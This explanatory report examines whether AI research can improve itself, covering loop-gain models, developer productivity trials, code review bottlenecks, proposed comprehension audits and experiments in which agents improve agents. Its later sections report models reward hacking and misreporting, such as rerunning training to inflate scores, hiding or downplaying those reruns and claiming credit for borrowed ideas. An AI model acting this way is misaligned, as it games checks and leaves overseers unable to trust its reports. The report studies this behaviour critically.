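R = closure × gain / hardness

An improvement grows from one round to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. R therefore plays the same role as k but also accounts for diminishing returns. Closure can be high with people in the loop if they check and adopt good results efficiently, and it can be low in a fully automated laboratory if most of the AI's results fail their tests.

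Burtsev's formula does not include funding or staff numbers. More of either makes research faster, but in the basic model it speeds up feedback and hardening equally. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that R is above 1.

However fast the research goes, an improvement can multiply by at most R during each delay. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Shortening the delay to three months raises that limit to about fivefold.

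The standard equations reach infinity at a definite date if r is above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can't happen if each generation of AI takes a fixed minimum time, because only so many generations fit into any period, though growth might still be faster than exponential. Chalmers' example escapes this limit only because each generation takes half as long as the last. At present a large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although developers can also improve a model without retraining it from the start. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, add that in finite natural systems such growth normally levels off into an S-shaped curve long before it gets near infinity.

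Burtsev's own model also levels off, because hardness rises as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. He used 50 percent of that limit to represent human-level AI and 80 percent to represent superhuman AI, then compared how long AI takes to get from one to the other at several values of the recursive gain. Without feedback, it takes 72 years. With a gain of 0.5, the time falls to 53 years even though R never comes near 1. Gains of 3, 6 and 15 reduce it to 12 years, 2.7 years and less than six months, respectively.

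Burtsev says these scenarios are illustrations, and their results depend mostly on the assumptions. The 72 years follow from his choice of how quickly research gets harder. The two fastest scenarios start with R above 1 (1.5 and 3.75), so they assume that AI research can sustain itself today.

His model of several laboratories is more useful for comparing AI with Engelbart's case. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements. Neither can sustain its progress alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. This gives some support to Hanson's view that an industry sharing its tools can accelerate when no single member could. It also means that we could infer little about the growth of computing as a whole from even a correct estimate for ARC alone.

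### A human team and an AI system in the same model

A simple example applies the same calculation to both kinds of loop, using only illustrative numbers. The human team resembles ARC, and the AI system does most of its own research but still needs people for some steps. *Uptake* is the share of each improvement that the researchers use.

| Illustrative quantity | Human team with new tools | AI research system |
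|---|---|---|
| Closure (share of research time that the tool speeds up) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Uptake | 1/3 | 1 |
| Return to research | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Loop gain k at the start (the three multiplied) | 0.2 | 1.08 |
| Length of one round | 6 months | 3 months |

Suppose the human team's tool becomes 10 percent better. The team learns to use only a third of the improvement, so the part of its work that uses the tool goes 3.3 percent faster. That part is half of the total, so the team's research overall speeds up by 1.7 percent. With a return of 1.2, this speedup makes the next version of the tool 2 percent better. Over successive versions, the gains add up to 12.5 percent for the tool but only about 2 percent for the team's research, which would be very hard to notice without careful measurement.

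The AI system uses the whole 10 percent. Its research goes about 9 percent faster, and the next version is nearly 11 percent better. The gains grow to about 12 percent in the sixth round, a year and a half after the start. Then they shrink, because the tenth of the work that people do takes up a growing share of each cycle. Research speed levels off at about 3.6 times the original. If people do only 1 percent of the work, the gains keep growing until the thirteenth round, and research speed levels off at about 55 times the original.

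Neither closure nor uptake explains the difference alone. If the human team used every improvement in full, its k would be 0.6. If the tool instead sped up 90 percent of the team's work but uptake stayed at a third, k would be 0.36. If human reviewers accepted only half of the AI system's useful results, its k would fall to 0.54. This is a real possibility for automated alignment research, where people may have good reason to reject results they can't check.

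The return to research matters just as much. Closure and uptake can't exceed 1, so no loop in this example can sustain itself unless the return is above 1. With a return of 1.0, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use, the AI system starts at 0.9 and its gains shrink from the first round. ARC's history is some evidence about uptake and closure, but we can't use it to estimate the return to AI research.

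### Which numbers are estimates and which are guesses

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3- to 10-fold | Inferred from the computing power needed to reach a given performance, with little data on models since 2024 |
| Yearly growth in staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold | Headcounts, which include people who do no research |
| Return to research | Central estimates mostly 0.8 to 1.9 | Past progress in computer chess, computer vision and language models |
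| Capability gained from better algorithms | 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency | Benchmark scores compared with training computing power |
| Research effort gained from more capable AI | About 9 percent per index point | Rough calculation from a survey of one company's engineers |
| Substitution of labor for computing power | 2.58 or −0.10 | 27 yearly observations of four companies |
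| Share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers | None | No public data |
| Burtsev's recursive gain, closure and hardness | Various | Chosen to produce different scenarios |
| Burtsev's delay | 6 months | Assumed as plausible |

The estimates for capability growth come from better data than most, but they also depend on a guess. Tadepalli used 96 tasks that METR had timed with skilled people. To estimate the share of research that AI can do, he had to assume that the work inside AI companies has the same mix of short and long tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task and rated how automated each one is, but it has published only the totals.

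Some of the best-known figures are judgments. Forethought, a research group, estimates about a 50 percent chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress, and its piece gives only qualitative reasons. Tadepalli's 49 percent doesn't confirm that estimate, or vice versa, because it is a share of simulated cases rather than a degree of belief.

Tadepalli calculated that learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it can't show how much the dispute over that requirement matters.

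AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the companies publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. The companies could also randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing power and compare the results, though Cunningham and colleagues admit this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

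## Trials and studies of people working with AI

The models of AI research depend on how much faster people work when their AI gets better, which hardly anyone has measured. Trials of people working with AI are the most direct source of this figure. They are also the nearest modern equivalent of Engelbart's laboratory, because people remain involved in the work as their tools improve. But the trials test only half of the bootstrapping loop, which is whether a better tool speeds up people's work. They don't test whether the faster work leads to a better tool.

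### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial found that AI slowed people down. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already helped to maintain (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

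Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Listing the tasks first matters because a programmer with AI might otherwise split the work into smaller pieces and seem to get more done. If the toss allowed AI, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model, usually with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

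The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Tasks randomly assigned to allow AI took 19 percent longer than the others. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning who read a description of the trial predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40 percent.

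Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and reading the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well. They said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project, for example that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it.

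Earlier trials had found gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, a 2026 paper on two AI software projects, summarizes three field experiments with 4,867 developers. AI raised the number of tasks they completed by 26 percent and helped less experienced developers most. These developers used older tools than METR's programmers did, so better tools can't explain the more favorable results. METR's programmers had unusually little to gain because they already knew their projects well. Senior staff at AI companies may also have little to gain for this reason, though they also write a lot of new experimental code.

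The trial tested 16 people using early-2025 AI tools, and its confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent. It may also have missed some of the work where AI helped most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

Unreliable output and missing background knowledge limit both people using AI and AI working alone. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these projects without help, but left out documentation or important tests. A person loses time fixing such gaps, and an AI working alone has to notice them before it can fix them.

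### Why METR changed the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February but called them an unreliable signal.

| Trial and group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
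|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that AI first slowed the returning programmers and later sped them up, but both of the later intervals include zero effect. Even the larger time saving would make a researcher only about 10 percent faster if such tasks filled half of their working time.

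The true saving was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. According to METR (2026), one programmer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, and another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it unclear how long a task had taken.

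A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates speed-ups of 5 to 25 percent from the same data, depending on how it adjusts for the missing tasks and people. Its author deliberately leaned toward high values, so the range is better evidence of how much the adjustments matter than of the true effect. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that newer models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

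But refusing to give up a tool doesn't prove that it saves time. ARC's staff also resisted giving up NLS, and its effect on their speed is unknown.

### One model against another

METR's options included running shorter experiments, paying participants more, and giving everyone the same task. It gave everyone the same task in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Because some people won't work without AI, METR gave all participants an Anthropic model, randomly assigning them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

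For a feedback loop, this is a better question than whether AI helps at all, because it concerns how much an improvement in AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds about 15 percent. A 1.8-fold gain would meet that threshold only if the two models were no more than about four points apart.

That calculation assumes that all research speeds up as much as this one task, which is unlikely. The participants and their models could check every attempt by timing the script, so the pilot provides little evidence about work that is harder to check, such as choosing which experiment to run.

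### What people believe about their own speed

In the 2025 trial, the programmers' estimate of how AI changed their task times differed from the measured effect by almost 40 percentage points. Yet they could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for each task correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

People can underestimate as well as overestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which people finished a small standard programming task 56 percent faster but estimated the speedup at about 35 percent. We therefore can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

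Self-reported gains from AI can mislead partly because people report how much faster they work, when what matters is how much more valuable their work is. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, when the chart wasn't worth a week of work.

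Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

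Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of k uses Anthropic engineers' own report of a fourfold gain. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count time saved on tasks they would not otherwise have done, which would overstate the gain. If the true gain was twofold, k would be 0.28 instead of 0.56.

More studies won't settle the matter unless they measure the same thing. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, while a typical study used five. They concluded that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer that holds everywhere.

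Someone who mistakenly thinks AI is helping will keep using it on tasks where it isn't, which can slow them down. An AI working alone doesn't have this problem, but its developers still need a reliable way to measure whether the self-improvement loop is speeding up.

### Learning time

Becker and colleagues found that the 2025 slowdown was similar for the 44 percent of programmers who had used Cursor before and for those who hadn't. They also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Inexperience with the tools is still a possible explanation, because they left open whether much longer practice would help.

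The change between the two trials probably came more from better models than from practice, but the returning programmers had both better models and more practice, and the data can't separate the two effects. The participant who wrote about the first trial thought that later models did far better with much less guidance. This is nearly the reverse of Engelbart's training problem, because a better language model can need less instruction, and people give that instruction in ordinary language.

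People are still learning to work with coding agents. Directing several agents at once is a different job from writing code, and respondents to METR's survey had used coding agents for only seven months on average. Respondents with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, but people who gain more are also more likely to keep using the tools.

Learning time mainly limits people. A company can copy all of a trained model's skills, so an AI working alone doesn't start each round as a beginner. It may still have to learn how a particular project works, which the programmers in METR's trial had spent five years doing.

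### When agents write more than people can read

Faster individual work doesn't always mean an organization finishes more. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from a company that tracks programmers' activity to study 718 firms between 2021 and early 2026. They compared early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests (sets of changes sent to a colleague for review). The number of tasks and projects the firms completed rose by a small, statistically insignificant amount, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, and more of the submitted changes needed revision.

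Some of this shortfall would occur even if review were no slower. By Amdahl's law, if writing code is half of the work and becomes 1.3 times as fast, output rises by only 13 percent. Longer reviews then reduce that gain. The firms chose when to adopt agents, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it covers far more people and measures finished work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company under a "2x" mandate. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. After adjusting for size, pull requests written with AI took 22 percent longer from start to finish than others by the same author in the same month. The company later started sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. This shortened the wait for many of them,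 but substantive reviews never returned to their earlier speed.

Reviewers can also keep up by reading less carefully. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience. They wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines, and reviews took about 3.5 times as long to arrive. The rise in approval followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which suggests that improvements in the agents don't explain it. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell. One programmer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described colleagues who "want an approval, they don't want a review".

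*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) has the fullest data on AI projects in particular, drawn from the open-source code of 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that the median regular contributor submitted rose by 183 percent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the earlier rate on changes with visible AI use, and to 46 percent on the rest. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or somewhat more, on nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different subsets of the data, and cleaner code would also draw fewer comments. But it is what we would expect if reviewers' time stayed fixed while the amount of code grew.

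*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that people review agents' code changes less often than they review each other's, but that the gap has been narrowing.

Human review slows a person using AI whenever a colleague has to approve the result, but it slows an AI working alone only if someone decides that a person must check its work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that AI reviewers usually begin within one to five minutes of a submission, though starting quickly doesn't show that they catch what a careful person would. A company can therefore remove this delay whenever it likes, but it will then know less about what its AI has built. That loss is likely to be greater for alignment results, which often have no test to run.

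### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that AI companies should have to show that people still understand the work they approve. They argue that approval means little without that understanding, and quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and were not significantly faster on average. If that holds more widely, people who rely on AI may gradually lose the skills they need to review its work.

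In a comprehension audit, independent auditors who know the company well choose a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change in how the company trains its models. They call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of about 90 minutes. The staff must explain, without help from AI, how the work is designed, how it behaves and why they made the choices they did. At least one of them has to understand each important part. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers don't know. If the staff fail, the company must pause development of that work and any release that depends on it until they understand the work well enough to explain it. Repeated failures lead to wider suspensions.

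The auditors would check only a sample. If people fail to understand a share p of the work, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 25 percent, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one gap. With p at 5 percent, the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits would therefore detect a general loss of understanding with fairly few checks, but could easily miss a few dangerous gaps. To find those, the auditors would have to look for warning signs, such as large changes that drew hardly any comments.

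Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, excluding auditor training and access setup. This estimate probably leaves out the larger burden on staff. Because the auditors could choose almost anything, staff would have to study work they might otherwise accept on trust, and keep doing so as the volume grows. The proposal would deliberately keep a human bottleneck, which would slow an AI working alone as well as a person using AI, because in both cases somebody would have to understand the result before the company could safely count on passing an audit.

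Nobody has tried such an audit at a leading AI company, and the grading rules are untested. Auditors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to fail it, and a company in a close race has a reason to weaken the rules. Some researchers want to automate AI research and have AI check it instead of people. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be an adequate substitute for human review. That is a good reason to keep people involved for now, but the reason would be weaker if AI reviewers proved better than people at finding serious faults.

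### Whether a laboratory has to wait for society

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organizational change, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace at which AI transforms society. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues treat such a bottleneck as something to work on, and ask how testing could become faster without becoming less safe. Engelbart had made much the same argument about offices.

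One reply is that a laboratory improving its own AI doesn't need to wait for hospitals or regulators, because it is the first user of each new model and can change its own working methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives this reply some support. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

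The position about society and the one about a laboratory are compatible, because AI research could speed up a great deal while most hospitals and offices change at their usual pace. Kapoor and colleagues treat self-improvement as a separate question and plan to measure it. They expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones.

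However, a laboratory is also an organization. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied did not have to wait for society either, yet most of their extra code did not become extra output. Even at the leading companies, people are still part of the process. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. As long as the research still needs people, a laboratory's progress depends partly on how quickly its staff can change their daily work.

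Slow change in the rest of society limits a person using AI in almost any job, and it limits an AI working alone wherever the results need outsiders' approval or money. A laboratory can train a successor without either for a while, but eventually it needs customers who find uses for its models, or investors who expect customers to find them, much as ARC needed its sponsors.

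## Experiments in which AI agents improve AI systems

In the trials with programmers, a better tool helped only to the extent that people used it. In other experiments, an AI agent does the work, while people set the task and check the result.

Most of these experiments follow the same cycle. The agent proposes a change to a piece of AI software, tests the changed version, keeps the change if the score went up, and repeats the process from the version it kept. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study systems that improve against a fixed measure supplied from outside the system.

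Such a cycle can raise a score for weeks without being recursive. Suppose an agent spends a week making a program that trains a small model much faster. The agent itself is still no better at speeding up programs. If it rewrites its own code instead, it may become better at speeding up programs. Good's loop also requires the rewritten agent to be better at rewriting agents, and only that ability raises the loop gain k.

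Agents have improved quickly at AI development tasks scored by a fixed measure. In a test called PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on one GPU, a chip used to train AI, to improve small language models by training them further. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 percent in September 2025, Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 percent by March 2026, and a system built on Opus 5 scored 44.7 percent by August. But the agents taking the test didn't build the more capable agents that came after them, so the rise doesn't show whether agents are getting better at improving themselves.

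### AIDE², an agent that rewrites a research agent

The company Weco AI built a system called AIDE² to attempt the recursive version. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) is Weco's own account of the system's eight-day run, so the paper and the reports about AIDE² describe the same experiment.

AIDE² changes the *harness*, the code around an AI model that controls what the model reads, which attempt it works on next and when it stops. It doesn't change the model itself. One agent does research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target or improving an algorithm for a programming contest. For each task, it tries many solutions within a fixed dollar budget and submits one. A second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one so far. AIDE² then runs the rewritten agent on all the tasks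 and keeps it if its average grade is higher.

The research agent sees only a public score while it works. AIDE² grades it on private data, so an agent that only tunes its solutions to the visible data gains nothing. About a quarter of the working rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

In eight days without human help, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The best agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Five of the seven improvements came in the first half of the run. Of two further runs, one kept two rewrites and the other kept four.

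Most of the changes would be familiar to an engineer. The first agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt, so it tended to get stuck refining one idea. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. The first agent also put the full history of its work into most prompts, which grew until some runs crashed. The final agent uses a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts are up to 50 times shorter.

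The final agent includes a patch for one task's scoring script, which had failed completely whenever a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired this flaw when it could have exploited it. But the patch could also have raised the agent's score without making it any better at research, so the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 does not by itself prove that its research improved.

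The better evidence comes from four sets of tasks that were not used to choose the rewrites. Higher scores are better in each row, but the scales differ.

| Held-out test | First agent | Step 47 | Step 85 (final) | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
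| WeatherBench 2 (a weather model) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains over the first agent are real, but that agent was a pared-down version of an older Weco product and had plenty of room to improve. The final agent's lead over Weco's own agent on FML-Bench is well within the margin of error. The first three tests cover the same kinds of work as the tasks used for selection. Weather forecasting was new to the system, but that result comes from one task with three runs per agent. After step 47, only the contest score clearly improved.

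Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking. They asked agents to speed up small GPU programs, which the agents could time only in isolation, and then ran the programs in real training jobs. They counted a program as a hack if it crashed or kept less than half of its speedup. The hacking rate fell from 55 percent (21 of 38 cases) for the first agent to 32 percent (12 of 38) for the final one. The rate for Weco's own agent was 39 percent. Nobody had selected agents for lower hacking rates, and the researchers can't say which rewrites caused the drop. One possible cause is an instruction that the final agent adds to its prompts, reminding the model that it will be scored on hidden data.

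These results don't show that the improved agents were better at improving agents, because Weco's own agent wrote every rewrite during the eight days. Each agent that AIDE² kept was the next to be edited, but never edited anything itself.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test". They put the step-47 agent in charge of rewriting and compared it with Weco's own agent in the same role. Each did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and Weco's agent after about 40, which could mean the step-47 agent improves faster. But the results varied so much between runs that the researchers call the test inconclusive, and they say a decisive version would be prohibitively expensive.

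The step-47 agent had clearly beaten Weco's agent on three of the four held-out tests, so it was better at research tasks, but it was not measurably better at improving research agents. It may have a modest advantage that three runs were too few to detect. At present, AIDE² provides good evidence that an agent can improve another agent's code, but almost no evidence about k.

### The cost of checking

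In AIDE², testing a rewrite takes far more resources than writing it. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures the resources that self-improvement takes in several other systems. Its "RSI tax" is the number of tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) an agent uses to improve itself rather than to do its tasks, including those used on attempts it throws away.

Zhang and colleagues gave agents a series of 105 programming tasks from seven software projects and another of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, using two models. The agents could learn from completed tasks before attempting later ones. Three of the systems, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, propose changes to the agent's code or skills and test them on earlier tasks. They were compared with an agent that never changes and one that only keeps a short note, which it revises after every four tasks by looking at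 its recent failures, without testing whether the new version is better.

| System | Average accuracy | Total tokens | Share of the RSI tax spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | No tax |
| Short note | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | None |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 55.0% | 2.73 billion | 93.6% |

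The short note did at least as well as the three elaborate systems in every setting and used 66 to 71 percent fewer tokens on average. Checking used many tokens because the systems had to rerun the whole agent on old tasks, often for several candidates at each update. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had and 182 million on the 89 tasks themselves.

When checking accounts for three-quarters of the cost of improvement, an agent that proposed changes for free would cut the cost of each round by only a quarter. This is the review bottleneck from the models of loop gain, except that a machine does the reviewing.

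The comparison is somewhat unfair to the elaborate systems. EvoSkill was designed to test its candidates on a fixed set of tasks, and it kept retesting old versions because Zhang and colleagues had to adapt it to a changing set. The series were also short. Agents working on the software projects lost everything they had learned after 15 tasks, whereas a company might recover the cost of improving an agent by using it on millions of tasks. Token counts are an imperfect measure of cost, because providers often charge less for text that a model has read before. The accuracy differences are also small. The note's lead over Meta-Harness in its best setting is one task out of 89, and nobody repeated the runs.

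The note also depended on checks that someone else had supplied. Every task came with an official pass or fail, so the agent knew which failures to study. If a revision made the note worse, the agent would find out only by failing later tasks. Finding out this way is acceptable for a programming assistant but less so for a system that is training its own successor.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that in the most general case, no checker that always reaches a decision can reject every false improvement and accept every real one. The proof uses a proposed program whose behavior depends on the checker's verdict. This limit does not apply if the tests have a fixed length and the list of candidates is finite, as in AIDE². But then the guarantee covers only the test score, which may be a poor guide to the ability people care about.

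### Epoch AI's test with an unseen method

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes as a law that what can be checked, rather than AI's capabilities, determines which directions self-improvement can take. A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that a checkable score is not enough for self-improvement.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way to train language models. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

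On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, so at equal training time it achieved only 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also presented old ideas as new, so the Epoch researchers had to check everything by hand.

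The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper, which made the task much easier. Astra got the highest score of all by rebuilding part of SDPO, but did not mention where its method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results and claimed credit for a change that contributed little. Neither matched the original SDPO. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but it still fell short. The agents therefore had trouble implementing a known idea as well as coming up with one.

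The 15 percent figure does not measure a share of what a human researcher can do. Most research ideas fail, and published ones are mostly those that worked, so a typical researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might not have found anything like SDPO either. SDPO is also only one method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had already reported that Sol did not reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

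In both PostTrainBench and Epoch AI's test, agents try to train a language model to a higher score. On PostTrainBench, they can get a long way by applying known methods well. Epoch AI asked for something better than the known methods. A clear score did not help the agents find it, but it did let them inflate their results through reward hacking. Reward hacking also occurred in a smaller test, where agents tried to train an image-recognition program as fast as possible. The post about it is titled *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* ("sota" means "state of the art").

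### Research questions without a score

Much AI research has no score for an agent to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when changes in a table of data make a model's predictions unreliable. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

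The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Most of the project's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the results were weak, and moved on to less interesting ones. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no solution of this kind existed. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

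Kirgis and colleagues identify five weaknesses: poor judgment of what makes research publishable, unimaginative responses to problems in the design, failure to abandon an approach that wasn't working, poor use of time and money, and a tendency to forget instructions. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model instead used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left, and produced a paper that was no better.

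The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but gave the most serious objections no more weight than minor ones. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI can already judge research better than it can do it.

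Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Sol, which took part in both experiments, hid its reruns in Epoch AI's but honestly reported a negative result in the other. One possible reason is that Epoch AI's task had a number that reruns could raise, while a research paper has none.

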